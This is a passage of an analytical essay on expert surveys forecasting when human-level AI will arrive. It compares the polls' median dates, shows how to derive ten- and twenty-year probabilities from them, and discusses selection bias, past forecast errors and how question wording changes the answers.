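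Goertzel and colleagues reported that even the most pessimistic participants gave at least a 10% chance to some of the milestones within a few decades. They also asked how an extra $100 billion a year in funding would change the dates. Participants moved their estimates by only a few years, and several thought that so much money would slow the field down because scholars would focus on raising and administering it. Many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. If they were right, a funder could not dismiss the early dates just because spending on general AI was low.

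The participants differed most about danger. They were asked how likely the first machine to pass the Turing test would be to harm humanity if an open-source project, the American military or a private company built it. Four of the 21 put the probability above 60% in all three cases.

The second poll took place at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom, both at the Future of Humanity Institute, collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They defined a human-level machine as one that can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This definition requires more mental ability than Müller and Bostrom's standard of "most human professions", but no physical skill. Respondents had to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress.

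| | Earliest answer | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest answer except "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% year | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% year | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% year | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* gives 2015 as the first quartile for the year by which respondents saw a 10% chance of human-level AI, but in the original report 2015 is the earliest answer anyone gave. The mistake makes it look as if a quarter of the respondents saw a 10% chance within four years.

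The correct quartiles show more agreement about the 10% year than about the later dates. The middle half of the answers spans ten years for the 10% year, 40 for the 50% year and 150 for the 90% year. About three quarters of the people who gave a 10% year chose 2030 or earlier. Two of the 35 respondents implied that nobody would ever build such a machine. Three more put the eventual chance between 50% and 90%, so they had no 90% year.

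Philosophers, AI researchers, other computer scientists and people from elsewhere gave similar answers. This could mean that technical knowledge made little difference to the forecast, or that the conference attracted people who already agreed. The survey also included only six philosophers and eight AI and robotics researchers, too few to show any but very large differences. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the results "with a large grain of salt". Sandberg, posting as Anders3 (2011) in *When will we get our robot overlords?*, thought the results fitted earlier polls because people who answer such surveys tend to think about the subject similarly.

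The respondents also estimated the probability that IBM's computer Watson would beat two human champions at *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz that relies on puns and general knowledge, in a match that was only weeks away. Their median estimate was 64.5%, and none went above 90%. Watson won, though one result can't show whether 64.5% was a good estimate. Still, a group carried away by enthusiasm for AI would probably have given a higher one.

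The third set of probabilities came from Alexander Kruel's interviews with 37 people with expertise related to AI, which started in 2011 and probably finished in 2012. He asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming favourable political and economic conditions and no global catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) gives median dates of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%, based on the 20 people who answered in full.

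Kruel's 50% year is the earliest in any of these polls, probably in part because a machine could meet his definition without common sense, social skills or a body. His assumption of favourable conditions also rules out more possible delays than an assumption that there will be no catastrophe. The other 17 interviewees are another source of doubt, because people who decline to put numbers on a date may well see the future of AI differently from those who do. Seven of the 17 did give enough detail for a partial forecast.

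Kruel also asked his interviewees how likely it was that badly designed AI would wipe out humanity, and most seem to have found the idea implausible. Tim Finin put the probability at 0.001, Brandon Rohrer put it below 1%, and Pat Hayes answered "zero" and called the idea ludicrous. But Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. A funder who accepted the interviewees' median year for a 10% chance of human-level AI would still have needed a separate argument that such AI would be dangerous.

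### Hanson's question about past progress

Robin Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he returned to a conference on probabilistic methods in AI, his old speciality. In his post *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5–10% of the distance from where it had stood to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with twenty years' experience roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked experts he met at other events the same question and added their answers to the post.

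If a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and continues at the same speed, the whole journey takes 20/*f* years and the part still to come takes

20/*f* − 20 years

An answer of 10% implies 180 more years, and 5% implies 380. Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

The experts' answers varied a great deal by subfield:

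| Subfield | Expert and year | Share of the distance covered in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Less than 1% |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level 20 years earlier |
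| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% |
| Natural language processing | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% |

Hanson's method has an advantage over the polls. Researchers know the history of their own subfield much better than the future of AI as a whole, and a question about the past gives them less opportunity to be optimistic about their own projects. Hanson also asked them to judge each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might have redrawn its boundaries to fit whatever had since gone well.

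The calculation's weakness is that it projects a date from past progress by assuming a constant speed, which some of the later answers contradict. Mitchell and Shanahan saw no acceleration in 2012. But David Kelley, who worked on big data, reported in 2015 that progress had sped up in the previous two or three years, and in 2016 Kautz and the roboticist Jeff Legault both saw acceleration over the previous five. Even without these later answers, a funder in 2013 could have known that computers had become enormously faster during the twenty years in question, and that nobody could say how further increases in speed would affect progress over the remaining 90 or 95% of the distance.

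It is also unclear how progress in separate subfields would lead to a machine with general ability. If such a machine needs human-level skill in every subfield, the date depends on the slowest one, and Dollar's answer for robotic grasping implies a wait of almost two thousand years. If a few central abilities are enough, the date could be much earlier. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. On this assumption, Hanson's answers imply a date of 2392.

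The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI included a similar question, and AI Impacts used 107 of the answers. The implied date was 2056, more than three centuries earlier than Hanson's and the same as the median 50% year that respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI. Two thirds of the respondents said progress in their area was accelerating.

Hanson objected that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. The 2016 survey included just eight such people, and their answers implied a date of 2162, while the answers of people with less than ten years' experience implied 2044. Experience therefore accounts for part of the gap. AI Impacts offers two explanations for the difference between older and younger researchers. Most of the progress may have been recent, so that the veterans' average includes many slow years that are no longer very informative. Alternatively,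 the newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, which would make the veterans' estimates more reliable.

Hanson's survey is still the most serious challenge to the early dates in the other polls. If researchers had covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in the twenty years before 2012, they would have had to move 19 times as fast to cover the rest by 2032. Someone confident in both the 5% and the steady pace would have given human-level AI almost no chance by then. According to AI Impacts, Hanson thought AI was still too far away for it to be useful to build a research field around its risks. But about fifteen informal answers and a doubtful assumption of constant speed don't justify that much confidence. A person could take Hanson's extrapolation as their best guess and still see a 5% or 10% chance that progress would speed up enough to bring human-level AI within a few decades.

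### The results side by side

In the polls that asked for probabilities, including Müller and Bostrom's, the median 10% year is always between 2020 and 2028. The median 50% years run from 2035 to 2050 and the median 90% years from 2070 to 2150. Müller and Bostrom's 10% year was therefore not peculiar to their sample, but the agreement is weaker evidence than four separate polls would normally provide, because many of the respondents came from the small community around artificial general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom noted a significant overlap between attendees of AGI-09 and the Winter Intelligence conference. The groups furthest from that community, at AI@50 and in Bainbridge's poll, gave the latest single dates, but neither was asked for a 10% year.

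In the table, three years separated by slashes are the median 10%, 50% and 90% years.

| What the pollster asked for | Poll | Answers | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date | Michie, 1972 | About 62 | 2022 |
| One date | Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 | 2085 |
| One date (the earliest) | AI@50, 2006 | 123 | After 2056 |
| One date | Klein, 2007 | 888 | 2030–2050 |
| Probabilities | AGI-09, 2009 (Turing test) | 21 | 2020 / 2040 / 2075 |
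| Probabilities | Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | 2028 / 2050 / 2150 |
| Probabilities | Kruel, 2011–2012 | 20 | 2025 / 2035 / 2070 |
| Probabilities | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 |
| Past progress | Hanson, 2012–2017 | About 15 | 2392, by extrapolation |

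## The implied chance of arrival within ten and twenty years

A funder deciding in 2013 whether to fund safety research needed to know how likely human-level AI was by 2023 or by 2033. The pollsters had asked for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, so the funder had to estimate these probabilities from those years. For Müller and Bostrom's respondents, this gives a chance of about 12% within ten years and between a quarter and a third within twenty. Unless a source is named, the percentages below are calculated from the published medians, not reported by the pollsters.

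### Straight lines between the medians

The median 10% year among all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents was 2022, and the median 50% year was 2040. Between those dates the probability rises by 40 percentage points in 18 years, or about 2.2 points a year if it rises evenly. The year 2023 comes one year after the 10% year, so the chance by then is about 12%. The year 2033 comes eleven years after it, which gives about 34%. In general, if *a* is the 10% year and *b* is the 50% year, the chance of arrival by a year *t* between them is

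*F*(*t*) = 10% + 40% × (*t* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

The TOP100 group's 10% year was 2024, just after the ten-year window ends. When the 10% year falls after the window, the line can start at zero in the year of the poll and rise to 10% in the 10% year, which gives the TOP100 a 9% chance by 2023. Their 50% year was 2050, so linear interpolation between 2024 and 2050 gives 10% + 40% × 9/26, or about 24%, by 2033.

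| Group | Counted from | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2013 | 10% | 26% |
| AGI | 2013 | 12% | 34% |
| EETN | 2013 | 14% | 27% |
| TOP100 | 2013 | 9% | 24% |
| All four groups | 2013 | 12% | 34% |
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | 2009 | 9% | 28% |
| Winter Intelligence | 2011 | 6% | 15% |
| Kruel's interviews | 2012 | 8% | 38% |

The straight line has little effect on the ten-year figures, because in most of the polls the ten-year window ends within a year or two of the 10% year. It affects the twenty-year figures much more, because without it the medians for all respondents show only that the chance by 2033 is between 10% and 50%.

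The older polls need a further step before a funder in 2013 could use them. Their twenty-year windows end in 2029 and 2031, and some of the probability fell on years that had already passed without human-level AI. The chance of arrival by 2033, given that nothing had arrived by 2013, is

(*F*(2033) − *F*(2013)) / (1 − *F*(2013))

The implied chance of human-level AI arriving within the same twenty years is 18% for Winter Intelligence and 34% for AGI-09. The second figure is almost twice the first, although the median years by which people at the two conferences gave human-level AI a 50% chance were only a decade apart.

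### Smooth curves

A smooth curve represents a person's probability more realistically than straight lines that change slope in 2040. Statisticians often model waiting times with a log-normal or gamma distribution. In both, the probability of arrival per year starts at zero, rises to a peak and then declines in a long tail.

Measured from 2013, the medians for all respondents are 9, 27 and 62 years. A log-normal curve assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then

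*F*(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/27) / *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and *σ* measures the spread. The bell curve reaches 10% at 1.28 standard deviations below its middle, so a curve that passes through the first two medians needs *σ* = ln(27/9)/1.28, or about 0.86. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. Values of about 2.15 and 14.8 years make it pass through the same two medians.

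| Curve through the 10% and 50% years | By 2023 | By 2033 | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 12.2% | 34.4% | 2075, as given |
| Gamma | 12.0% | 34.7% | 2074 |
| Log-normal | 12.3% | 36.3% | 2094 |

The choice of curve changes the ten-year chance by less than one percentage point and the twenty-year chance by at most two. The gamma curve also reaches 90% within a year of the date respondents gave for that probability, although the fit did not use that date.

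This doesn't work as well for every group. A gamma curve can match any two points exactly but usually not three, and the TOP100 medians (11, 37 and 57 years) are hard to fit because the gap before the 50% year is long and the gap after it is short. The usual solution is least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. For the TOP100 medians, that curve gives only about a 1% chance of HLMI by 2024, the median year given for a 10% chance. It gives about a 10% chance by 2033, less than half the straight-line figure.

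In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) found the same fault in the individual curves from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. When a gamma curve could not match all three of a person's answers, least squares tended to match two and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This happens because least squares gives a five-point error the same weight everywhere, though such an error halves a 10% chance and changes a 50% chance by only a tenth. Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three answers, which hardly changed the combined result because most of the original fits were acceptable. Someone who fits a single curve to one set of medians has no other fits to dilute a bad one, and should check that the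 curve passes near the 10% year.

### The median probability and the average probability

A curve drawn through the median years also gives the median probability for each year. For example, half of the respondents gave HLMI at least a 10% chance by 2022, so 10% was the median probability for that year. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, a 2013 paper on combining expert judgements, proves that taking the median of the years and taking the median of the probabilities give the same result under certain conditions.

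In practice, the median of curves fitted to each person's answers also agrees fairly well with the plain median of the answers. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each of five levels of automation. For 14 of the resulting 15 dates, the two medians were within three years of each other.

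For early dates, the group's average probability is usually higher than its median, because no answer can be below zero but a few can be far above the rest. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2033 at 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 10% and the average is 25%.

The Winter Intelligence quartiles are lopsided in this way. A person at the first quartile for both questions gave a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040, which implies 32% by 2031. A person at the third quartile for both gave 2030 and 2080 for the same chances, which implies 11% by 2031. The median dates imply 15%, so the first-quartile estimate is about 17 points above the median estimate, while the third-quartile estimate is only about 5 points below it.

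In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) averaged the forecasts from the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. They first fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, then took the mean of the curves for each year. The average chance of HLMI reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45. A straight line between those points gives 11% within ten years and 22% within twenty, close to the TOP100 figures, although the 2016 definition of HLMI was much stricter.

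The medians from the 2012–2013 poll aren't enough to calculate the same average, but the 2023 survey suggests how large the difference might be. It asked some respondents for the probability of HLMI within ten years, and according to Adamczewski their median answer was 10% and their mean was 18%. For twenty years, the median was 30% and the mean 35%. If Müller and Bostrom's respondents disagreed to a similar extent, their mean ten-year probability was well above 12%, perhaps closer to 20%. This is only a rough guide, since the two surveys asked different questions and were separated by ten years of progress in AI.

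Averaging the years instead of the probabilities gives a much lower chance. Müller and Bostrom's mean 10% year was 2036, which implies a chance of about 4% by 2023 and 9% by 2033. A few very late answers cause most of that difference. The effect was more extreme in the 2023 survey's question about when machines could take over every occupation. The median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, and the mean was 784,000 years.

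Even without such outliers, averaging years can produce an opinion that nobody holds. TU Delft's *More on averaging quantiles* gives an invented example in which two engineers estimate the chance that a dike will fail. One is nearly sure that it lies between 2% and 10%, the other between 75% and 90%. Averaging their probabilities with equal weight gives a range from 2% to 90%, which preserves the disagreement. Averaging their percentile values gives a range from about 39% to 50%, which both would reject.

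*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found, however, that averaging percentile values did better than averaging probabilities for professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Averaging percentile values always gives a narrower distribution, which helps when forecasters are too unsure as a group. But economic forecasters don't give answers thousands of years apart, and they can't answer "never".

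Choosing between the median and the mean probability is harder. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* showed that the median is better calibrated when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Neither condition was safe to assume for AI researchers in 2013. Adamczewski used the median in 2024 but had very low confidence that it was better than the mean. A funder could reasonably have used either, and the mean would probably have given a higher chance of early arrival.

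### The AGI group and the "never" answers

The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and its medians for 10% and 50% are the same as the whole sample's. The 34% chance within twenty years is therefore also the AGI group's figure. The figures for the other three groups are between 24% and 27%.

Leaving out the AGI group would move the combined 50% year to between 2048 and 2050 but hardly change the 10% year. The implied chance of arrival by 2033 would then be between 24% and 29%. Counting each group equally gives 28%, and weighting the four groups' figures by their number of responses gives 29%. A funder who distrusted conferences on general AI should therefore have put the twenty-year chance at about a quarter instead of a third. The ten-year chance would have stayed near 10%.

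Müller and Bostrom also left the "never" answers out of their medians, including seven for the 50% year. Counting those seven as the latest answers would move that median three or four places later in the ranking. If many people chose 2040, the median would stay the same. If it moved to 2045, the chance by 2033 would fall from 34% to 29%.

An average of probabilities can include people who consider HLMI impossible by counting their answers as 0%. Two of the 35 Winter Intelligence respondents apparently took that view. If the other 33 gave an average of 16%, including those two would lower it to 15%. Fitted gamma and log-normal curves, however, both rise towards 100% eventually, so they cannot represent someone who sees a one-in-five chance that HLMI will never come. The resulting distortion is probably small over ten or twenty years.

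### If the silent authors saw no chance at all

The previous calculations all describe people who answered, but 71 of the TOP100 authors did not. Suppose every one of them would have given HLMI a zero chance of arriving before 2033. The average over all 100 authors would then be

(29 × 24% + 71 × 0%) / 100 ≈ 7%

Even on an extremely pessimistic assumption about those who did not respond, the field's most-cited authors would on average have given HLMI about a 7% chance of arriving within twenty years and a little under 3% within ten. The assumption is almost certainly too pessimistic, since the two authors who answered the follow-up e-mail expected HLMI earlier than their group did. If those who did not respond gave half as high a probability as those who did, the twenty-year average would be about 15%.

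This calculation treats 24% as the average probability given by the 29 who answered, but it is an estimate of their median. Averages for early dates tend to exceed medians, so the true result is more likely to be above 7% than below it, though the published medians don't guarantee this. They imply only that about 15 of the 29 gave at least a 10% chance by 2024. If those 15 gave exactly 10% even for 2033, and the other 14 gave 0%, the average over 100 authors would be 1.5%.

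The 7% also depends on taking a plain average. Some forecasters prefer to average odds, because a plain average barely changes when a very small probability becomes even smaller. They convert each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the odds of all *n* people together, take the *n*th root and convert the result back to a probability. In Adamczewski's example, two people answer 1% and 10%. If the first person's answer drops to 0.1%, the plain average falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, while the result of the odds method falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

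Under that method, a single answer of zero makes the whole group's estimate zero, and 71 people gave that answer. The method is sound if anyone who answers zero knows that the event is impossible. Few people could have known that about a technology twenty years away, and Adamczewski worries that such extreme answers are overconfident. A plain average seems better here because it lets the sceptics lower the estimate without letting any one of them reduce it to zero.

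### Publishing two points instead of a median

Adamczewski recommends that pollsters never reduce their results to the year with a 50% chance. If there is room for only one sentence, he wants it to give two points on the distribution, so readers can see the experts are unsure. For the 2023 survey, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103.

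The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Earlier charts of the survey had a narrow shaded band around the average curve, which showed how precisely the pollsters had measured the average. Some casual readers may have mistaken this band for the range of expert opinion, which would cover almost the entire chart.

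Some evidence supports his concern about how people use a single headline number. The 2023 survey asked separately about automating all tasks and automating all occupations. The 50% years were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two questions are nearly equivalent. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found that seven reported at least one of these results. Six of the seven gave only the result for tasks, and none gave only the result for occupations.

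To prevent this, he combined the answers to both questions into one curve. That is sensible for a headline, but it has a large effect on the early years. The chance reaches 20% by 2031 in the original curve for tasks, but not until 2048 in his combined curve. Much of the delay comes from including the occupations question, and some comes from using medians. Readers who care about the next ten or twenty years would need to know about both choices.

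The pollster's choice of two points also matters. Müller and Bostrom gave the 50% and 90% years in their abstract and left the 10% year to the tables. In Adamczewski's format, the straight lines for their whole sample give a 20% chance by about 2027 and an 80% chance by about 2066. For the TOP100, the dates are about 2031 and 2065. A funder who read either pair of dates in 2013 would have seen at once that the respondents gave HLMI at least a one-in-five chance of arriving within twenty years.

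## How reliable such expert answers are

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave human-level AI about a 12% chance of arriving within ten years and between a quarter and a third within twenty. A funder in 2013 had several reasons to doubt these numbers. Optimists may have been more likely than others to work on AI and to answer polls about it. Earlier forecasters had often been wrong, nobody had practice at this kind of forecast, and changing a question's wording can shift the answers by decades. Some of these problems would make the near-term probability too high, while others only make it less certain.

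### Enthusiasm and inside knowledge

The clearest sign of selection comes from a collection of public predictions about human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and AI Impacts later edited it and sorted the predictors by occupation. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the median year by which each group thought human-level AI would more likely than not exist:

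| Group | People | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 6 | 2101 |

The groups are small, but an 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher is what one would expect if optimism drew people into AGI research. A student who expects human-level AI in 20 years has much more reason to spend a career on it than one who thinks it is 200 years away. This self-selection would make a poll of AGI researchers lean towards early dates even if everyone answered honestly, and a poll of AI researchers in general would probably lean the same way, though less.

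The gap could also exist because AGI researchers know more about the subject. Someone who has worked on image recognition for ten years may know little about attempts to combine perception, memory and planning in one system, and may judge the whole field by progress in their own area. In that case, the AGI researchers' dates would be better. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* could not rule this out. To separate the two explanations, a pollster would need to know what people believed before they chose their field.

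The groups disagree much less about early dates. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the most optimistic AGI researchers predict dates only about five years earlier than the most optimistic AI researchers do, while the least optimistic in each group differ by at least sixty years. This comparison uses one date per person, so it doesn't show by what year anyone expected a 10% chance of human-level AI. But the groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed also differed much less on the year for a 10% chance than on the year for a 50% chance.

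People who volunteer a prediction in public are also a selected group, because someone with an exciting date has more reason to publish it. AI Impacts compared the early polls with public statements by similar people and found that the polls gave dates about a decade later on average, although about half of the polls hardly differed from the statements. Polls are therefore somewhat safer to rely on than collected quotations. In a 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, Muehlhauser considered the TOP100 poll the best of the early ones. In the others, most participants either worked outside AI or were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or the pollsters had not chosen them by any objective criterion.

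Later surveys tested whether enthusiasts were responsible for the early dates given for a 10% chance of HLMI. In 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered payment and, according to Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the 15% who took part, only 7.6% had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. The combined forecast of all respondents still gave HLMI a 10% chance within four years. ChatGPT had launched by then, but a similar survey in 2016 had already given HLMI a 10% chance within nine years.

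Selection therefore probably inflated the near-term probability in the early polls, and the 2012–2013 figures are probably also too high if sceptics were missing from the responses. Among those who answered, however, the effect of selection looks modest. Replacing the AGI group's answers with the TOP100's lowers the chance of human-level AI within ten years from 12% to 9%, and within twenty years from 34% to 24%.

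### The record of earlier predictions

The best-known study of past forecasts, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), used an older version of the same collection. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and classed 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert. About a third of the expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the non-expert ones. Expert predictions were often fifty years apart. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing, and that recent forecasters were probably repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

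The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. The column with 62 entries recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition without further argument. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the mistake in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find it because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

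Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Of the AGI researchers' predictions, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8% of the AGI researchers'. These differences remove the support for the claim that experts guess just like laypeople, but they don't show that experts guess better.

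AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a separate problem with the comparison to failed predictions. Short predictions fail sooner, so even if people's forecasting habits never change, failed predictions should look shorter than predictions in general. Suppose thirty people make predictions in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, and each time ten say "in 10 years", ten say "in 20" and ten say "in 30". By the end of 2010, 60 of the 120 predictions have failed. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, although these make up only a third of the total. Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions looked like predictions in general, which would suggest that recent forecasters differed from earlier ones.

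Some AI researchers earned their reputation for failed promises. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to about 1994. But Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), found that writers often exaggerate the early hype. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained several plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing. After about 1973, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. About 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or the people Kruel interviewed, so there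 are far fewer independent opinions than predictions.

Experts have also been too pessimistic. Muehlhauser's *When Will AI Be Created?* (MIRI, May 2013) describes a poll at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, where 43 participants guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. This happened in 1997. One participant named the right year, 13 guessed two to five years too early, and 28 guessed too late, 11 of them by at least 13 years. The remaining participant answered "never". These people worked on computer chess themselves, and chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades.

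Past errors are therefore a weak reason to lower the near-term probability. They are a better reason to doubt the precision of any date.

### Twenty years away, every year

In Armstrong's recount of AI predictions, about a third fell 10 to 25 years ahead, and more than a fifth were over 75 years ahead. These figures only partly support the common joke that AI has always been twenty years away, and the accusation behind it that forecasters choose a date soon enough to make their work seem important but late enough that nobody can hold them to it.

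The accusation also implies that the predicted date stays the same distance away as time passes. If forecasters had kept to a fixed date, later predictions would have given shorter waits. After removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the number of years until the predicted arrival. Predictions from before and after 2000 looked much the same. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the distance had little time to shrink.

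The older evidence is mixed. All six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But Michie's much larger poll of 1972 had a median of 50 years. Muehlhauser thought in 2013 that Michie's respondents had done fairly well, because their most common answer was "more than 50 years", though he added that this could mean several decades or thousands of years.

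A distance that never shrinks is not always a sign of bad forecasting. Suppose someone thinks that HLMI depends on a discovery with a 2% chance of happening in any given year, however long people have already been looking for it. The chance that it hasn't happened after *t* years is

0.98^*t*

Suppose an expert thinks that human-level AI, if it has not yet arrived, has about a 2% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it has still not arrived falls to one half after about 34 years, so in 2013 she gives 2047 as her 50% year. If it has not arrived by 2023, she gives 2057, which is ten years later than her first answer even though she has made no mistake.

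Muehlhauser suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years. Less than ten years seems too soon for something with no clear path to it, and more than fifty seems overconfident unless they have a particular obstacle in mind. Judging by eye from a chart of past forecasts, he thought the median predicted date had moved later by about one year per calendar year, so that it stayed 10 to 50 years away.

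His suggestion is a particular problem for the 10% years. In the four early polls that asked for probabilities, the median 10% year was between 9 and 17 years ahead. If many respondents chose the earliest year that sounded respectable, the estimate of a 10% chance within about a decade reflects habit and contains little information about AI. The true chance could then be higher or lower, so this flaw only widens the uncertainty. The habit can't be very rigid, though, since researchers surveyed in 2023 put the 10% year only four years ahead.

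According to a theory called the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the theory were right, younger people should also predict longer waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a person's age and the predicted wait.

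### When experts judge well

In the psychological research that Armstrong and Sotala summarize, experts do best when they perform the same kind of task repeatedly, the things they judge don't change, and they can break the problem into parts. Feedback, preferably immediate, matters most. Astronomers can predict eclipses decades ahead, and project managers are often good at estimating how long other people's projects will take because they have seen many projects finish.

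A forecast of HLMI has almost none of these advantages. It concerns a single event involving a machine nobody has seen, and researchers keep changing how they hope to build it. They also disagree about what the parts of the problem are. Feedback may take decades, and even then it is weak. Someone who gave 2022 as their 10% year would learn little if HLMI had not arrived by then, because they had given that outcome a 90% chance.

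The reliability of the answers also depends heavily on whether HLMI requires new ideas or only a lot of work, because people can estimate work fairly well but are poor at predicting insights. In the early 1920s, David Hilbert, one of the best mathematicians alive, reportedly told an audience that all of them would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a proof of a third statement, about a number built from the square root of 2. He had the order backwards. A proof of the third statement came within a few years and one of Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser told the story in 2013.

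Muehlhauser cited a large review of past technology forecasts, Mullins (2012), which found that forecasts based on quantitative trends were usually more accurate than expert judgement. But nobody had a suitable trend for forecasting HLMI. Computing power per dollar had grown steadily, but estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he spoke to expected software to be the main obstacle. Some extrapolations of computing power gave dates close to those in the polls, but this is weak confirmation because the respondents had probably heard of the extrapolations.

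He also noticed that when he persuaded people that part of their reasoning about timelines was wrong, for instance how they interpreted past failures, they rarely changed their overall date. They may not have based the date on the reasons they gave.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) points out that the average of many unreliable guesses is still sometimes fairly accurate. This happens when the errors cancel out. If most respondents share the habit that Muehlhauser suspected, averaging their answers won't remove its effect. We can't tell from the respondents' lack of expertise whether 12% was too high or too low, so it again widens the uncertainty.

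### Answers that depend on the question

The AI Impacts surveys since 2016 include experiments on wording. Grace and colleagues gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups of researchers. The groups are alike on average, so large differences between their answers must come from the questions.

The 2023 dates for every task and for all occupations came from one such pair of questions, and Adamczewski later combined the dates. The last two columns below show the results of applying the straight-line method from the previous section to them.

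| Question | 10% year | 50% year | Chance by 2033 | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 22% | 42% |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 | 7% | 13% |

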